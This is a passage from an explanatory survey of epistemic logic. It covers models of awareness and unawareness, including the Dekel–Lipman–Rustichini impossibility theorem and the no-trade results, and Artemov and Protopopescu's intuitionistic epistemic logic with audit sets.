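A limit on computation is closer to what we usually mean when we say that someone could have worked something out. Duc's thesis gives the examples of finding the shortest tour through a set of towns and finding a winning strategy in chess, where an agent may have to act long before it finishes the calculation. In *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, Duc looks for a concept of knowledge that generalizes both implicit and explicit knowledge and suits agents who are rational but not "hyper-rational".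 It is natural to include what an agent can work out before it has to act, which depends on the deadline as well as the agent. A chess player may be able to find the winning move in an hour but not in a minute. The operations in the table do not represent this, since they treat every use of modus ponens alike, however long the formulas are.

### When the missing item is a concept

Let r now be "there are kangaroos on Cape York", and suppose that Iggy, who has never heard of kangaroos, explicitly knows p and p → q. He can infer q, but he can't explicitly know q → r, because he is unaware of r. In Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada's logic, [q ↪ r] therefore has no effect on him. Inference never changes what an agent is aware of, so further steps don't help. Iggy does not explicitly know r even after the logic's operation that draws every possible conclusion at once.

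A separate operation adds the atom r to what Iggy is aware of. This lets him wonder whether r is true, but it does not make him accept r or q → r. It would help more if someone reliable told him that q → r. In this logic, an agent who observes a formula accepts it and becomes aware of its atoms, so Iggy could then reach r in two inferences, as in the table.

Someone who accepted q → r long ago but has stopped thinking about kangaroos is in a better position. Once they become aware of r again, they explicitly know q → r and can infer r without being told anything.

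Duc's logic cannot represent Iggy's difficulty, because its agents can come to know every truth of propositional logic. ⟨F⟩X(r ∨ ¬r) is therefore a theorem for every atom r, and Iggy could go from total ignorance of kangaroos to explicit knowledge about them just by thinking. The obvious repair is to require that an agent already be aware of all the atoms in a formula before it can come to know the formula by thinking.

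### Becoming aware of new atoms

Van Ditmarsch, French and Velázquez-Quesada (2012), in *Action models for knowledge and awareness*, ask what an agent can know about atoms it is unaware of. Their answer is speculative knowledge, written S here. Sφ is true if φ is true at every accessible world and would remain true there under any interpretation of the atoms the agent is unaware of. Explicit knowledge is speculative knowledge together with awareness, so Xφ ↔ Sφ ∧ Aφ.

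If p is true at every accessible world but the agent is unaware of p, the agent implicitly knows p but does not speculatively know it, because p might have been false for all the agent can tell. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example of speculative knowledge that is less trivial than p ∨ ¬p. An agent that explicitly knows q and is unaware of p speculatively knows that if p is false, it will not explicitly know p ∧ q even after becoming aware of p. This holds whatever p means, because nobody can know a false conjunction.

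Implicit knowledge cannot be defined from speculative knowledge and awareness alone, but it can be once we add the operation of becoming aware. An agent implicitly knows φ exactly when it would explicitly know φ after becoming aware of all the atoms in φ. This equivalence assumes that becoming aware changes nothing else, which is less clear.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe Alfred, who is searching online for the result of yesterday's England football match. He sees a headline about a rugby match England also played, which he had not thought of, but the headline does not give the result. Let f be "England won the football" and g "England won the rugby". Their model of Alfred before he reads the headline has two worlds, with f true at only one and g true at both. If we simply add g to what he is aware of, he explicitly knows that England won the rugby, which he could not have learned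 from the headline.

They therefore use a more complicated operation, which makes Alfred aware of g and gives him both a world where g is true and worlds where it is false. He now rightly does not know who won, so he has lost his implicit knowledge of g. But the operation also changes g from true to false at the actual world, so Alfred's reading about the rugby match turns England's win into a loss. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues defend such changes by arguing that an atom's truth value does not matter until agents are aware of it.

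This is hard to accept if the actual world is supposed to describe what happened. It seems better to say that the first model was wrong. Nothing Alfred knew ruled out a defeat in the rugby, so that model should have included worlds where g was false. Adding g to his awareness would then have been enough to give the right result, and he would have lost no implicit knowledge, because he never had any about the rugby. The drawback is that whoever builds the model has to anticipate every concept the agent might acquire.

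Even with the right worlds, a new concept may change more than the awareness set. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) gives the example of a mathematician who becomes aware of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and learns nothing else. The mathematician may adopt different methods of proof and change their beliefs about what is true. So if L stands for belief, we should not expect all of an agent's implicit beliefs to persist. Implicit knowledge of facts about the world is more likely to persist, since becoming aware of a concept does not make those facts false or remove the information that supported them.

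However, an agent's implicit knowledge that it is unaware of something cannot become explicit, because the agent would have to become aware of that thing. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues imagine announcing to an audience, "You are not aware of the fact that Valencia oranges mature in November!" The announcement may be true when the speaker begins it, but it is false once the audience has understood it.

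## Can an agent know that there is something it is unaware of?

Nobody can explicitly know of a particular statement that they are unaware of it, but a family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist may know that the specialist has thought of things the doctor has not. Describing what this doctor knows requires a way to talk about what someone is unaware of without naming it. Economists began with a simpler question, whether awareness needs its own operator or can be defined in terms of knowledge.

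### Defining awareness from knowledge

In 1994 Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed this definition, where K has its classical reading and covers all of an agent's knowledge:

Aφ := Kφ ∨ K¬Kφ

An agent is aware of φ if it knows φ or knows that it does not know φ. Zoe knows that she cannot tell whether there is a dog in her yard, so she counts as aware of the possibility. Iggy, however, counts as unaware of kangaroos on Cape York.

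The definition is useless in S5 because it counts every agent as aware of every φ. S5 assumes negative introspection, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, which is equivalent to the definition's condition for awareness, Kφ ∨ K¬Kφ. Schipper notes that most economic applications assume negative introspection too.

The definition works for explicit knowledge in the S5 structures that Halpern axiomatized, where an agent is aware of a formula exactly when it is aware of all the formula's atoms. In these structures, Aφ ↔ Xφ ∨ X¬Xφ is valid. The left-to-right direction is weak negative introspection. The right-to-left direction holds because an agent who explicitly knows φ or ¬Xφ is aware of that formula, and therefore of φ, since both formulas contain the same atoms.

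Without S5 the equivalence can fail. Suppose an agent at w considers w, w1 and w2 possible, while at w1 it considers only w1 possible and at w2 only w2. Let p be true at w and w1 and false at w2, and let the agent be aware of p everywhere. At w it does not know p, because p is false at w2. It also does not know that it does not know p, because at w1 it does know p. By Modica and Rustichini's definition it is unaware of p, though it is aware of p and merely unsure whether it knows it. Hintikka rejected negative introspection because of agents like this one. So the definition is right only if unawareness is the sole reason an agent can fail to know that it does not know something.

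### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed that the trouble goes deeper than negative introspection. They worked with events instead of formulas. Let S be the set of all worlds. An event is any subset of S, so "there is a hen in the yard" is the set of worlds with a hen in the yard, and ¬E is the set of worlds outside E. K(E) is the event that the agent knows E, and U(E) is the event that the agent is unaware of E. The theorem has four conditions:

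- **Necessitation:** K(S) = S. The agent always knows the event that contains every world.
- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- **KU introspection:** KU(E) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of E.
- **AU reflection:** U(E) ⊆ UU(E). An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

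Together they imply that U(E) is empty for every event E, so the agent is never unaware of anything. The proof is short:

1. By AU reflection, U(E) ⊆ UU(E).
2. By plausibility, applied to the event U(E), UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E).
3. By KU introspection, KU(E) is empty. So ¬KU(E) is S, and ¬K¬KU(E) is ¬K(S).
4. By necessitation, K(S) is S, so ¬K(S) is empty.

None of this requires an accessibility relation, or even requires everything the agent knows to be true. K(E) could mean that the agent gives E a probability of at least 90%, since this reading also satisfies necessitation.

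Let E be the event that there are kangaroos on Cape York. KU introspection implies that there is no world where Iggy knows that he is unaware of E. The sentence "Iggy does not know that he is unaware of E" is therefore true at every world, which makes it the same event as "it is raining or it is not raining". Iggy knows that it is raining or not, so he knows that he does not know that he is unaware of E. Plausibility then implies that he is aware of the event that he is unaware of E, and AU reflection implies that he is aware of E itself. The suspicious step is the inference from what Iggy knows about rain to what he knows about his unawareness of E, which relies on treating the two sentences as the same event.

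### Distinguishing sentences, or adding spaces

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini pointed out that this step assumes that if two formulas are true at exactly the same worlds, the agent knows one wherever it knows the other and is unaware of one wherever it is unaware of the other. Every model that describes agents purely by events makes this assumption, but awareness structures do not. Let k be the atom "there are kangaroos on Cape York". In Halpern's structures ¬X¬Ak and p ∨ ¬p are both valid, and so true at the same worlds, but someone who is aware of p and not of k explicitly knows only p ∨ ¬p. Plausibility, KU introspection and AU reflection still hold for explicit knowledge, but necessitation, in the form that the agent knows every valid formula, fails.

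This solution relies on sets of formulas, which Konolige had criticized from the start. In 1991 Elias Thijsse wrote that a purely semantic approach would be preferable but was probably "intrinsically impossible". In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper found one by replacing the single set of worlds with several separate spaces, each with its own vocabulary.

Take the firm whose owner has thought of a lawsuit and whose potential buyer has thought of an innovation. Their model has four spaces:

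- The richest has four worlds, which settle both whether the lawsuit happens and whether the innovation does.
- The lawsuit space has two worlds, which settle only the lawsuit.
- The innovation space has two worlds, which settle only the innovation.
- The poorest has one world, which settles neither.

Each world in a richer space reduces to a world in a poorer space, which omits whatever the poorer space's vocabulary cannot express. An event consists of worlds in one space together with all the richer worlds that reduce to them. An agent knows an event if the event contains every world the agent considers possible, and is aware of the event if all those worlds belong to spaces that can express it.

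At every world in the richest space, the owner considers possible only the two worlds of the lawsuit space. He is therefore unaware of the innovation and does not know whether there will be a lawsuit. At each of those two worlds, the buyer considers possible only the single world of the poorest space, so the owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. Modica and Rustichini used separate spaces for a single agent in 1999, but simply adding a second agent to their model would force the owner to regard the buyer as aware of everything the owner is aware of.

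All four of the theorem's conditions, suitably restated, hold in these models, yet agents can be unaware of things because negation works differently. Let D(E) be the set of worlds in spaces that can express E. Then ¬E contains only the worlds of D(E) that are not in E. In the third step of the proof, KU(E) is still empty, but its negation is now D(E) rather than the set of all worlds. An agent knows D(E) exactly when it is aware of E. So ¬K¬KU(E) is the event that the agent is unaware of E, and the proof establishes only that U(E) ⊆ U(E).

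Halpern and Rêgo proved in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited* that these models, called unawareness structures, are equivalent to Halpern's awareness structures. Any structure of one kind can be converted into a structure of the other kind that agrees with it about every formula of explicit knowledge and awareness, wherever the formula has a truth value. To convert an awareness structure into one with several spaces, they make a copy of each world for every set of atoms. A formula keeps its truth value at a copy if the copy's set contains all the atoms in the formula. The same axioms are therefore complete for both kinds of structure. The equivalence does not extend to awareness sets that contain p ∧ q without q ∧ p, because both formulas express the same event.

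According to Schipper, the two models differ in who could use them. An awareness structure describes the agents from outside, and if the buyer saw the structure for this example, she would presumably become aware of the lawsuit. An unawareness structure contains each agent's own view. The owner's view consists of the lawsuit space and the poorest space, which he could study without learning of the innovation. The difference matters in game theory, where players have to reason about the game themselves.

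### Elliott's reply

Elliott defends treating propositions as sets of worlds in a single space, an approach the theorem seems to refute. He keeps the assumption that sentences true at the same worlds express the same proposition, and argues that one can reasonably give up one of the four conditions. Which condition depends on whether K stands for belief or knowledge.

For belief, he gives up KU introspection. Suppose Iggy concludes that nobody is ever aware of any proposition, because talk of being "aware of" or "believing" propositions belongs to a false theory of the mind. Iggy has thought hard about whether he believes that theory, so he is aware of the proposition that he does not believe it. But he is convinced that he is not aware of that proposition. His conviction is false, but people can have false beliefs about their own minds, as about anything else. This seems a clear counterexample,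 and it does not depend on any view of what propositions are.

Elliott also gives a three-world model that violates plausibility, although the other conditions are meant to hold in it for belief. The agent believes a proposition q at no world and is unaware of q at one world. "The agent does not believe q" is therefore true at every world, so the agent believes it even where it is unaware of q, which plausibility forbids.

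A larger model has the properties he wants. Its worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At world 0 the agent is aware only of the proposition that is true everywhere and the one that is true nowhere, and it believes the first. At every later world n, it is aware of all propositions and believes that it is at world n − 1. Every proposition that is true somewhere is therefore believed at some world, so "the agent does not believe q" is never trivially true for a q that the agent at world 0 is unaware of. Plausibility, AU reflection and necessitation all hold. KU introspection fails at world 1, where the agent believes it is at world 0 and so wrongly believes that it is unaware of nearly every proposition.

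This solution is not available for knowledge. What an agent knows is true, so an agent who knew that it was unaware of E would be unaware of E. It would also be aware of being unaware of E and hence, by AU reflection, aware of E, which is a contradiction. Elliott instead gives up the second half of plausibility and accepts that an agent may know that it does not know something it is unaware of. If propositions are sets of worlds, and "Iggy does not know that he is unaware of kangaroos" is true at every world, then it is the same proposition as "it is raining or it is not raining", and Iggy knows it whenever he knows that. Elliott calls the theorem "an old problem dressed up in new clothes", because anyone who takes propositions to be sets of worlds already says that a person who knows p ∨ ¬p thereby knows q ∨ ¬q, whatever q is.

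Elliott is less sure about AU reflection. Suppose an alien says in its own language that Iggy is not aware of the proposition that skirnobs, a fruit from its planet, are poisonous. Iggy understands none of this but can think "what the alien just said is true". If two thoughts have the same content whenever they are true in the same metaphysically possible worlds, he may be aware of his own unawareness without being aware of anything about skirnobs. But he could also think "the kind of fruit the alien just mentioned is poisonous", which on this view has the same content as the thought he was supposed to lack. Awareness then becomes very easy to achieve, and even the tribesman Iggy could become aware of the kangaroos of Cape York by thinking of them in terms of their distance and direction. Elliott finds AU reflection more defensible if worlds are instead the possibilities that one cannot rule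 out by reasoning alone, since Iggy could not work out what the alien was talking about that way.

The reply succeeds as a defence, because the theorem gives someone who already accepts closure under logical equivalence no new reason to reject sets of worlds. But that closure is one of the forms of omniscience that Fagin and Halpern set out to avoid. Elliott's solution for knowledge also requires giving up Modica and Rustichini's definition, because K¬Kφ no longer guarantees that the agent is aware of φ.

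### Would the owner sell?

A share of the firm is worth $100 as things stand, $20 less with the lawsuit and $20 more with the innovation. If each has an independent probability of one half, someone who had thought of both would value a share at $100.

| Whose view | What they have in mind | Expected value of a share |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | the lawsuit | $90 |
| The buyer | the innovation | $110 |
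| The buyer, as the owner imagines her | neither | $100 |
| The owner, as the buyer imagines him | neither | $100 |

At a price of $100, the owner wants to sell and the buyer wants to buy. Each thinks the other is indifferent and therefore willing to trade. Their willingness is common certainty, meaning that both are certain of it, both are certain that both are certain of it, and so on.

This could not happen if the two differed only in their information. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in 1982 that when people start from the same probabilities, common certainty that they are willing to trade implies that they are indifferent. An eager buyer normally reveals that she has good news about the firm, and the owner should take this into account. Here the owner has no reason to do so, because nothing he has thought of could be the good news. (The shared starting point is somewhat artificial,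 as Schipper admits, since there was never a time when both had all the possibilities in mind. One should think of it as a way to say that their present beliefs fit together.)

But the example depends on the price being exactly $100. Suppose the buyer also has to pay a tax of $1 per share. The owner thinks she values a share at $100, so he would expect her to refuse to pay $101 and could no longer be certain that she is willing to trade. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proved a general result for models with finitely many worlds. If the agents' beliefs come from a common prior that meets a mild condition, it cannot be common certainty that they all strictly prefer to trade. Meier and Schipper later extended the theorem to infinite models. Schipper concludes that even tiny transaction costs rule out speculation that depends only on differences in awareness, and that unawareness therefore does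 not make every kind of behaviour possible.

The theorem is about what the two can be certain of, and does not cover what the owner should think if the buyer offers $101 anyway. His view of her rules out such an offer. A sensible owner would suspect that she had thought of something he had not, but an owner in an unawareness structure cannot, because he can only consider statements in his own vocabulary. The economists Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung proved another no-trade theorem for agents who always consider it possible that there is something they are unaware of. Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that people should generally suspect that they are unaware of something, since they have been surprised before.

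### "There is something I am unaware of"

Halpern and Rêgo found a way to express the owner's suspicion in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, which first appeared in 2006. They added variables that stand for formulas, together with the quantifiers ∀x ("for every formula x") and ∃x ("for some formula x"). Two formulas that look alike then have very different meanings:

- **X∃x¬Ax:** the agent explicitly knows that there is some formula it is unaware of.
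- **∃xX¬Ax:** there is some formula of which the agent explicitly knows that it is unaware.

If an agent is aware of a formula exactly when it is aware of every atom in it, there can be no particular formula that the agent explicitly knows it is unaware of (∃xX¬Ax). But the agent can explicitly know that there is some formula it is unaware of (X∃x¬Ax), because ∃x¬Ax does not name that formula.

Elliott has an example that seems to blur this distinction. Iggy gives the name "Silly" to the proposition with the shortest English sentence among all the propositions he is unaware of. He then thinks "I am not aware of Silly", which looks like knowledge about a particular proposition he is unaware of. Elliott replies that Iggy does not know which proposition he has named. He knows only that if "Silly" names anything, it names something he is unaware of, which is closer to X∃x¬Ax.

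In Halpern and Rêgo's example, agent 1 is an investor and agent 2 is a broker. Let p be "the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow" and q be "Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings tomorrow". Both are true in the model's only world. The broker's awareness set contains p, q and some formulas about who is aware of q. The investor's contains only p and ∃x(A₂x ∧ ¬A₁x), "there is something the broker is aware of and I am not". This last formula is true because the broker is aware of q and the investor is not. The investor therefore explicitly knows it without having thought of Amazon's earnings, and so has a good reason to hire the broker.

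In this model, the broker knows that he is aware of q and the investor is not. Strangely, he does not explicitly know that there is something he is aware of and the investor is not, because his awareness set lacks the quantified formula. Requiring agents who are aware of an instance to be aware of the corresponding ∃ statement would exclude such cases.

The variables must stand for formulas, not sets of worlds, because an agent can be aware of one formula and unaware of another that is true at the same worlds. Halpern and Rêgo count ∀xφ as true if φ is true for every quantifier-free sentence substituted for x. Allowing sentences with quantifiers would make the definition circular, because the truth of ∀x x ("every sentence is true") would depend on all its instances, including ∀x x itself.

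The language can encode first-order logic with a two-place predicate, so it is undecidable, unlike the logic of general awareness. No program can determine for every formula whether it is valid, although a program can list all the valid formulas.

### Agents who are unsure whether they have missed anything

The doctor who refers a patient is confident of having missed something. Other people only wonder whether they have. An agent of this kind should satisfy

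¬X∀xAx ∧ ¬X¬∀xAx

which means that it does not know that it is aware of everything and does not know that it isn't. But Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, point out that no agent in their earlier logic can satisfy this formula if atoms generate awareness and agents know what they are aware of:

1. The agent has the same awareness set at every world it considers possible.
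2. All the worlds share one language, so ∀xAx is either true at all these worlds or false at all of them. The agent therefore implicitly knows whether it is aware of everything.
3. ∀xAx contains no atoms, so when atoms generate awareness, every agent is automatically aware of it.
4. The agent therefore explicitly knows whether it is aware of everything.

So anyone who was unaware of something would know that they were. Iggy would know that there were thoughts he could not have, even though he had never met anyone from outside his tribe. The third step is also doubtful, because being able to think about "every statement" seems to be an ability one has to acquire.

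Halpern and Rêgo solved the problem of uncertainty by giving each world its own language, an idea borrowed from Modica and Rustichini. Suppose an agent is aware only of formulas built from p, and considers two worlds possible. The language contains only p at w1, and both p and q at w2. The agent is aware of the same formulas at both worlds, but at w2 there are also formulas it is unaware of, so it does not know whether it is aware of everything. For the doctor, who is sure of having missed something, we could use worlds with the languages {p, q} and {p, r}. The doctor is unaware of something at each world, but neither q nor r belongs to both languages.

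In this logic, one can again define awareness in terms of knowledge, by counting an agent as aware of φ if K(φ ∨ ¬φ) is true. This requires φ to belong to the language of every world the agent considers possible. Under minimal assumptions, the definition is equivalent to Kφ ∨ K¬Kφ, the one Modica and Rustichini started with. The part of the logic with only K and no quantifiers has exactly the axioms of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's unawareness structures.

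Ågotnes and Alechina's *A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness* (2014) adds two kinds of formula, rather than quantifiers, to the logic of general awareness. C₁ means that agent 1 is aware of everything, and R₂₁ means that agent 1 is aware of everything agent 2 is aware of. The doctor's knowledge of having missed something is then X₁¬C₁, and the investor's knowledge about the broker is X₁¬R₂₁. If agent 1 wonders whether it has missed anything, ¬X₁C₁ ∧ ¬X₁¬C₁ holds. In a preliminary version from 2007, this formula was satisfiable with the same language at every world, but only because the logic did not require atoms to generate awareness or agents to know what they were aware of. The 2014 version includes both conditions and adopts Halpern and Rêgo's idea of a separate language for each world.

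The resulting logic is decidable, and checking satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, as it is for general awareness. It covers all the examples that led Halpern and Rêgo to add quantifiers. However, R compares only two agents at a time. Suppose a medical researcher has thought of a treatment that has occurred to neither the doctor nor the specialist. One can use R to say that the doctor has missed something the researcher has thought of, and that the specialist has too. But one needs ∃x to say, without naming the treatment, that both have missed the same thing.

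## What is knowledge when truth consists in having a proof?

In every model so far, Mersenne's number is composite at each world where the rules of multiplication hold, whether or not anyone could prove it. Intuitionists do not separate truth from proof. L. E. J. Brouwer (1881–1966), the Dutch mathematician who introduced intuitionism, regarded mathematics as a creation of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* explains that, on this view, we can conceive of a statement's truth only through a mental construction that proves it. If truth depends on proof, it is closer to knowledge than it is in Hintikka's models, and different laws connect the two.

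### What counts as a proof

Brouwer's student Arend Heyting began to explain the logical connectives in these terms in 1928. Since the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic*, logicians have called his account and its variants the proof interpretation. They also call it the BHK interpretation, after Brouwer, Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov. Each clause describes a proof of a complex formula in terms of proofs of its parts:

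- A proof of φ ∧ ψ consists of a proof of φ and a proof of ψ.
- A proof of φ ∨ ψ is a proof of φ or a proof of ψ.
- A proof of φ → ψ is a method that turns any proof of φ into a proof of ψ.
- Nothing is a proof of ⊥, the contradiction, and ¬φ is short for φ → ⊥. So a proof of ¬φ is a method that would turn any proof of φ into a proof of a contradiction.

The classical law of excluded middle, p ∨ ¬p, is not generally valid on this reading, because it would require a proof or a refutation of every statement. The encyclopedia's example is the Riemann hypothesis. An intuitionist cannot assert that the hypothesis either holds or does not without a proof, a refutation, or a method that is sure to produce one or the other. The law does hold for some statements. For example, we can assert that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is either composite or not composite without doing the calculation, because dividing it by every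 smaller number would show which.

The step from ¬¬φ to φ fails too. A proof of ¬¬φ shows that nobody can refute φ, which is less than a proof of φ. For example, let φ be p ∨ ¬p, and suppose we had a refutation of it. Any proof of p would also prove p ∨ ¬p and so lead to a contradiction, which gives us a proof of ¬p. But a proof of ¬p also proves p ∨ ¬p, which contradicts the refutation. So ¬¬(p ∨ ¬p) has a proof for every p, and if ¬¬φ → φ were valid, p ∨ ¬p would have one for every p too.

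Valery Glivenko proved that a propositional formula is a classical tautology exactly when its double negation is intuitionistically provable. This is why intuitionists sometimes read ¬¬φ as "φ is classically true".

### States of information

In 1965 Saul Kripke gave intuitionistic logic a semantics that looks like Hintikka's but works differently. A model consists of states of information, and some states extend others. Zenger (2026), in *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge*, suggests thinking of a state as the set of theorems that mathematicians have proved by a certain time. An atom that is true at a state stays true at every later one. If we count each state among its own later states, the clauses that differ from the classical ones are:

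- φ → ψ is true at a state if ψ is true at every later state where φ is true.
- ¬φ is true at a state if φ is true at no later state.

Let p be the Riemann hypothesis, and suppose that nobody has proved it at state 1 but somebody has at a later state 2, so that p is true only at state 2. Its negation ¬p is not true at state 1 either, because p is true later, so p ∨ ¬p is not true at state 1. But ¬¬p is true there, since ¬p is true at neither state. The model therefore refutes both p ∨ ¬p and ¬¬p → p. Saying that a formula is not true at a state means only that nobody has established it yet.

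### Knowledge as the result of verification

In *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2016, first circulated in 2014), Artemov and Protopopescu add K to this logic by defining a proof of Kφ as conclusive evidence of a verification that φ has a proof. A verification is evidence good enough for practical purposes. Every proof is a verification, but a verification need not contain or produce a proof.

They compare Kφ with a construction in type theory, a formal language for mathematics and programming in which a statement is a type and its proofs are the elements of that type. Any type has a "truncated" version that preserves only the information about whether the original has an element. Similarly, Kφ conveys that φ has a proof without giving the proof.

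Their logic of knowledge, IEL, consists of intuitionistic propositional logic, modus ponens and three axioms:

- **Distribution:** K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).
- **Co-reflection:** φ → Kφ.
- **Intuitionistic reflection:** Kφ → ¬¬φ. What an agent knows cannot be false.

Without the third axiom, the system is their logic of belief, IEL⁻.

The first axiom is familiar from standard epistemic logic. The second looks absurd, but on the proof interpretation it asks only for a method that turns any proof of φ into a proof of Kφ, and checking the proof is such a method:

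1. Suppose that x is a proof of φ.
2. Checking x gives a proof that x is a proof of φ.
3. This is conclusive evidence of a verification that φ has a proof, so it is a proof of Kφ.

Artemov and Protopopescu therefore regard co-reflection as a truism. Read classically, it says that every truth is known. Either there is a dog in Zoe's yard or there is not, so by classical co-reflection Zoe would know which, although she can neither see nor hear it. This goes far beyond logical omniscience. Sato (2026), in *Intuitionistic and Constructive Modal Logics for Classical Modal Logicians*, points out that adding excluded middle to IEL makes φ and Kφ equivalent, so that K no longer does anything. (A well-known argument against intuitionism, that if every truth can be known then every truth is known, relies on this classical reading of its conclusion.)

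In IEL⁻, the third axiom, Kφ → ¬¬φ, is equivalent to the assumption that nobody knows a contradiction, ¬K⊥. The equivalence depends on the second axiom, co-reflection. If Kφ and ¬φ were both true, co-reflection would give K¬φ, and distribution would then give K⊥. So if we assume ¬K⊥, ¬¬φ follows from Kφ. Artemov and Protopopescu conclude that IEL does not distinguish knowledge from provably consistent belief, and they compare this with S5's failure to distinguish knowledge from true belief.

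### Knowing without a proof

Almost all classical epistemic logicians accept the principle of reflection, Kφ → φ. On the proof interpretation, the principle would require a general method for turning evidence that someone has verified φ into a proof of φ. Artemov and Protopopescu argue that no such method exists and give several examples of knowledge without proof.

One is a zero-knowledge protocol, a cryptographic procedure in which a prover convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the statement is that three colours are enough to colour a certain map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The prover has such a colouring. She shuffles the three colours, covers every country, and lets the verifier choose a border. She then uncovers the two countries on either side, and the verifier checks that their colours differ. They repeat this many times,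 and she reshuffles the colours each time.

If the map has 100 borders and no correct colouring exists, a cheating prover has at least one bad border in every round, so the verifier has at least a one in a hundred chance of catching her each time. Her chance of surviving 2,000 rounds is less than two in a billion. An honest prover convinces the verifier that a correct colouring exists, but he has seen only pairs of different colours in random order and could not colour the map himself.

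The other example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Most mathematicians could not produce a proof of it, yet an educated mathematician can credibly claim to know it on the authority of experts. Artemov and Protopopescu hold that it is legitimate to claim to know a theorem if one understands it and can use it in reasoning. (How much this example proves depends on whether a proof counts when somebody else has it.)

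Both examples show that someone can know a statement without having a proof to hand. Oddly, neither is a counterexample to reflection within IEL. The map has only finitely many possible colourings, so trying them all would settle whether one works. For any statement φ that we can settle in this way, reflection follows from intuitionistic reflection, because φ ∨ ¬φ has a proof and Kφ rules out ¬φ, leaving only φ. The verifier could therefore find a colouring by trying every possibility. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but the methods in the proof interpretation only have to work in principle.

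Fermat's Last Theorem has the form ¬φ, where φ says that a solution exists. Artemov and Protopopescu prove K¬φ → ¬φ. By intuitionistic reflection, K¬φ implies ¬¬¬φ, which is intuitionistically equivalent to ¬φ. So in IEL, a mathematician who knows the theorem on authority has a proof of it, namely that any solution would contradict what experts have verified. Hardly anyone would accept this as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which suggests that intuitionistic reflection is too strong for knowledge based on testimony.

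Their example of a stolen wallet is better. Your wallet is gone and there is a cut in your backpack, so you know somebody stole the wallet. A constructive proof of "somebody stole my wallet" would have to identify a thief, and you don't know who it was. The statement is not a negation, and no procedure is guaranteed to identify the thief.

### Audit sets

The models for IEL add a set E(u) to each state u, which Artemov and Protopopescu call its audit set. It contains the states where a verification could take place. Kφ is true at u if φ is true at every state in E(u), so an audit would confirm φ no matter how it went. The audit sets have to meet three conditions:

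- Every state in E(u) is later than u. This makes co-reflection valid, because whatever is true at u is still true at all later states.
- If v is later than u, then every state in E(v) is also in E(u). This guarantees that knowledge, like truth, persists.
- E(u) is never empty. This makes K⊥ false everywhere and gives intuitionistic reflection. The models for IEL⁻ do not have to meet it.

We can refute reflection by taking the two states from the Riemann example and letting both audit sets contain only state 2. This is Artemov and Protopopescu's countermodel.

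| State | p | ¬¬p | Audit set | Kp | Kp → p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not true | true | {2} | true | not true |
| 2 | true | true | {2} | true | true |

At state 1 the agent knows p but has no proof of it. A proof is still possible, because p is true at state 2. The table also shows why reflection fails only while information is incomplete. If no other state is later than u, E(u) can contain only u, so Kφ and φ have the same truth value there.

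For a similar reason, an agent can know a disjunction without knowing either disjunct. Suppose a state has two possible continuations, one where p is true and one where ¬p is, and its audit set contains only these two. The agent then knows p ∨ ¬p but neither p nor ¬p. K still differs from ¬¬, because ¬¬(p ∨ ¬p) is valid and K(p ∨ ¬p) is not. A statement can therefore be classically true without anyone having verified it.

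The logic of belief, IEL⁻, is less successful with beliefs that turn out to be false. Before Europeans reached Australia, all their evidence supported the statement that all swans are white. Artemov and Protopopescu represent this with a state that has two continuations, one where all swans are white and one where they are not, and an audit set that contains only the first. The agent therefore believes that all swans are white. This belief persists in the continuation with black swans, because verifications never lapse, and by co-reflection the agent also believes there that not all swans are white. It follows by distribution that the agent believes a contradiction, and hence every statement. IEL⁻ therefore cannot represent how Europeans changed their minds when they saw black swans.

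### What it means not to know

In IEL, ¬Kφ means that a verification of φ is impossible, not that the agent is ignorant of φ. This is equivalent to ¬φ. If a verification is impossible, so is a proof, since any proof is a verification. Conversely, ¬φ rules out Kφ by intuitionistic reflection.

Philip Percival rejected the equivalence of ¬Kφ and ¬φ because it seems to confuse a statement's being false with someone's not knowing it. Artemov and Protopopescu reply that he reads ¬ classically. They are right, but IEL still has no formula for ordinary ignorance, such as not knowing in 1900 whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. Kp is not true at state 1 of the model, but a formula expressing this would have to become false at state 2, where Kp is true, and no intuitionistic formula ever stops being true. Fagin and Halpern can express ignorance of p as ¬Xp.

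The two introspection principles become trivial, because Kφ → KKφ and ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ are both instances of co-reflection. Hintikka rejected the second because a person may gain information later, but that reason does not apply here, since ¬Kφ already rules out any later knowledge of φ.

More surprisingly, KKφ → Kφ is not valid. One counterexample has three successive states, with p true only at the last. The audit set of the first state contains the second and third states, and the other two audit sets contain only the third. At the first state, the agent knows that it knows p, but it does not know p. Each further K adds another step between the agent and a proof, much as when someone hears that another person has heard that an expert has checked the theorem.

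Li (2026), in *The Failure of the Uniform Interpolation Property of Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic IEL*, used these layers to answer a question that Sato had listed as open three months earlier. If a formula mentions p, can we always sum up what it implies about everything else in a single formula without p? Intuitionistic propositional logic allows this, but IEL and IEL⁻ do not. Li's counterexample is

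(q → p) ∧ (Kp → p) ∧ (p → r)

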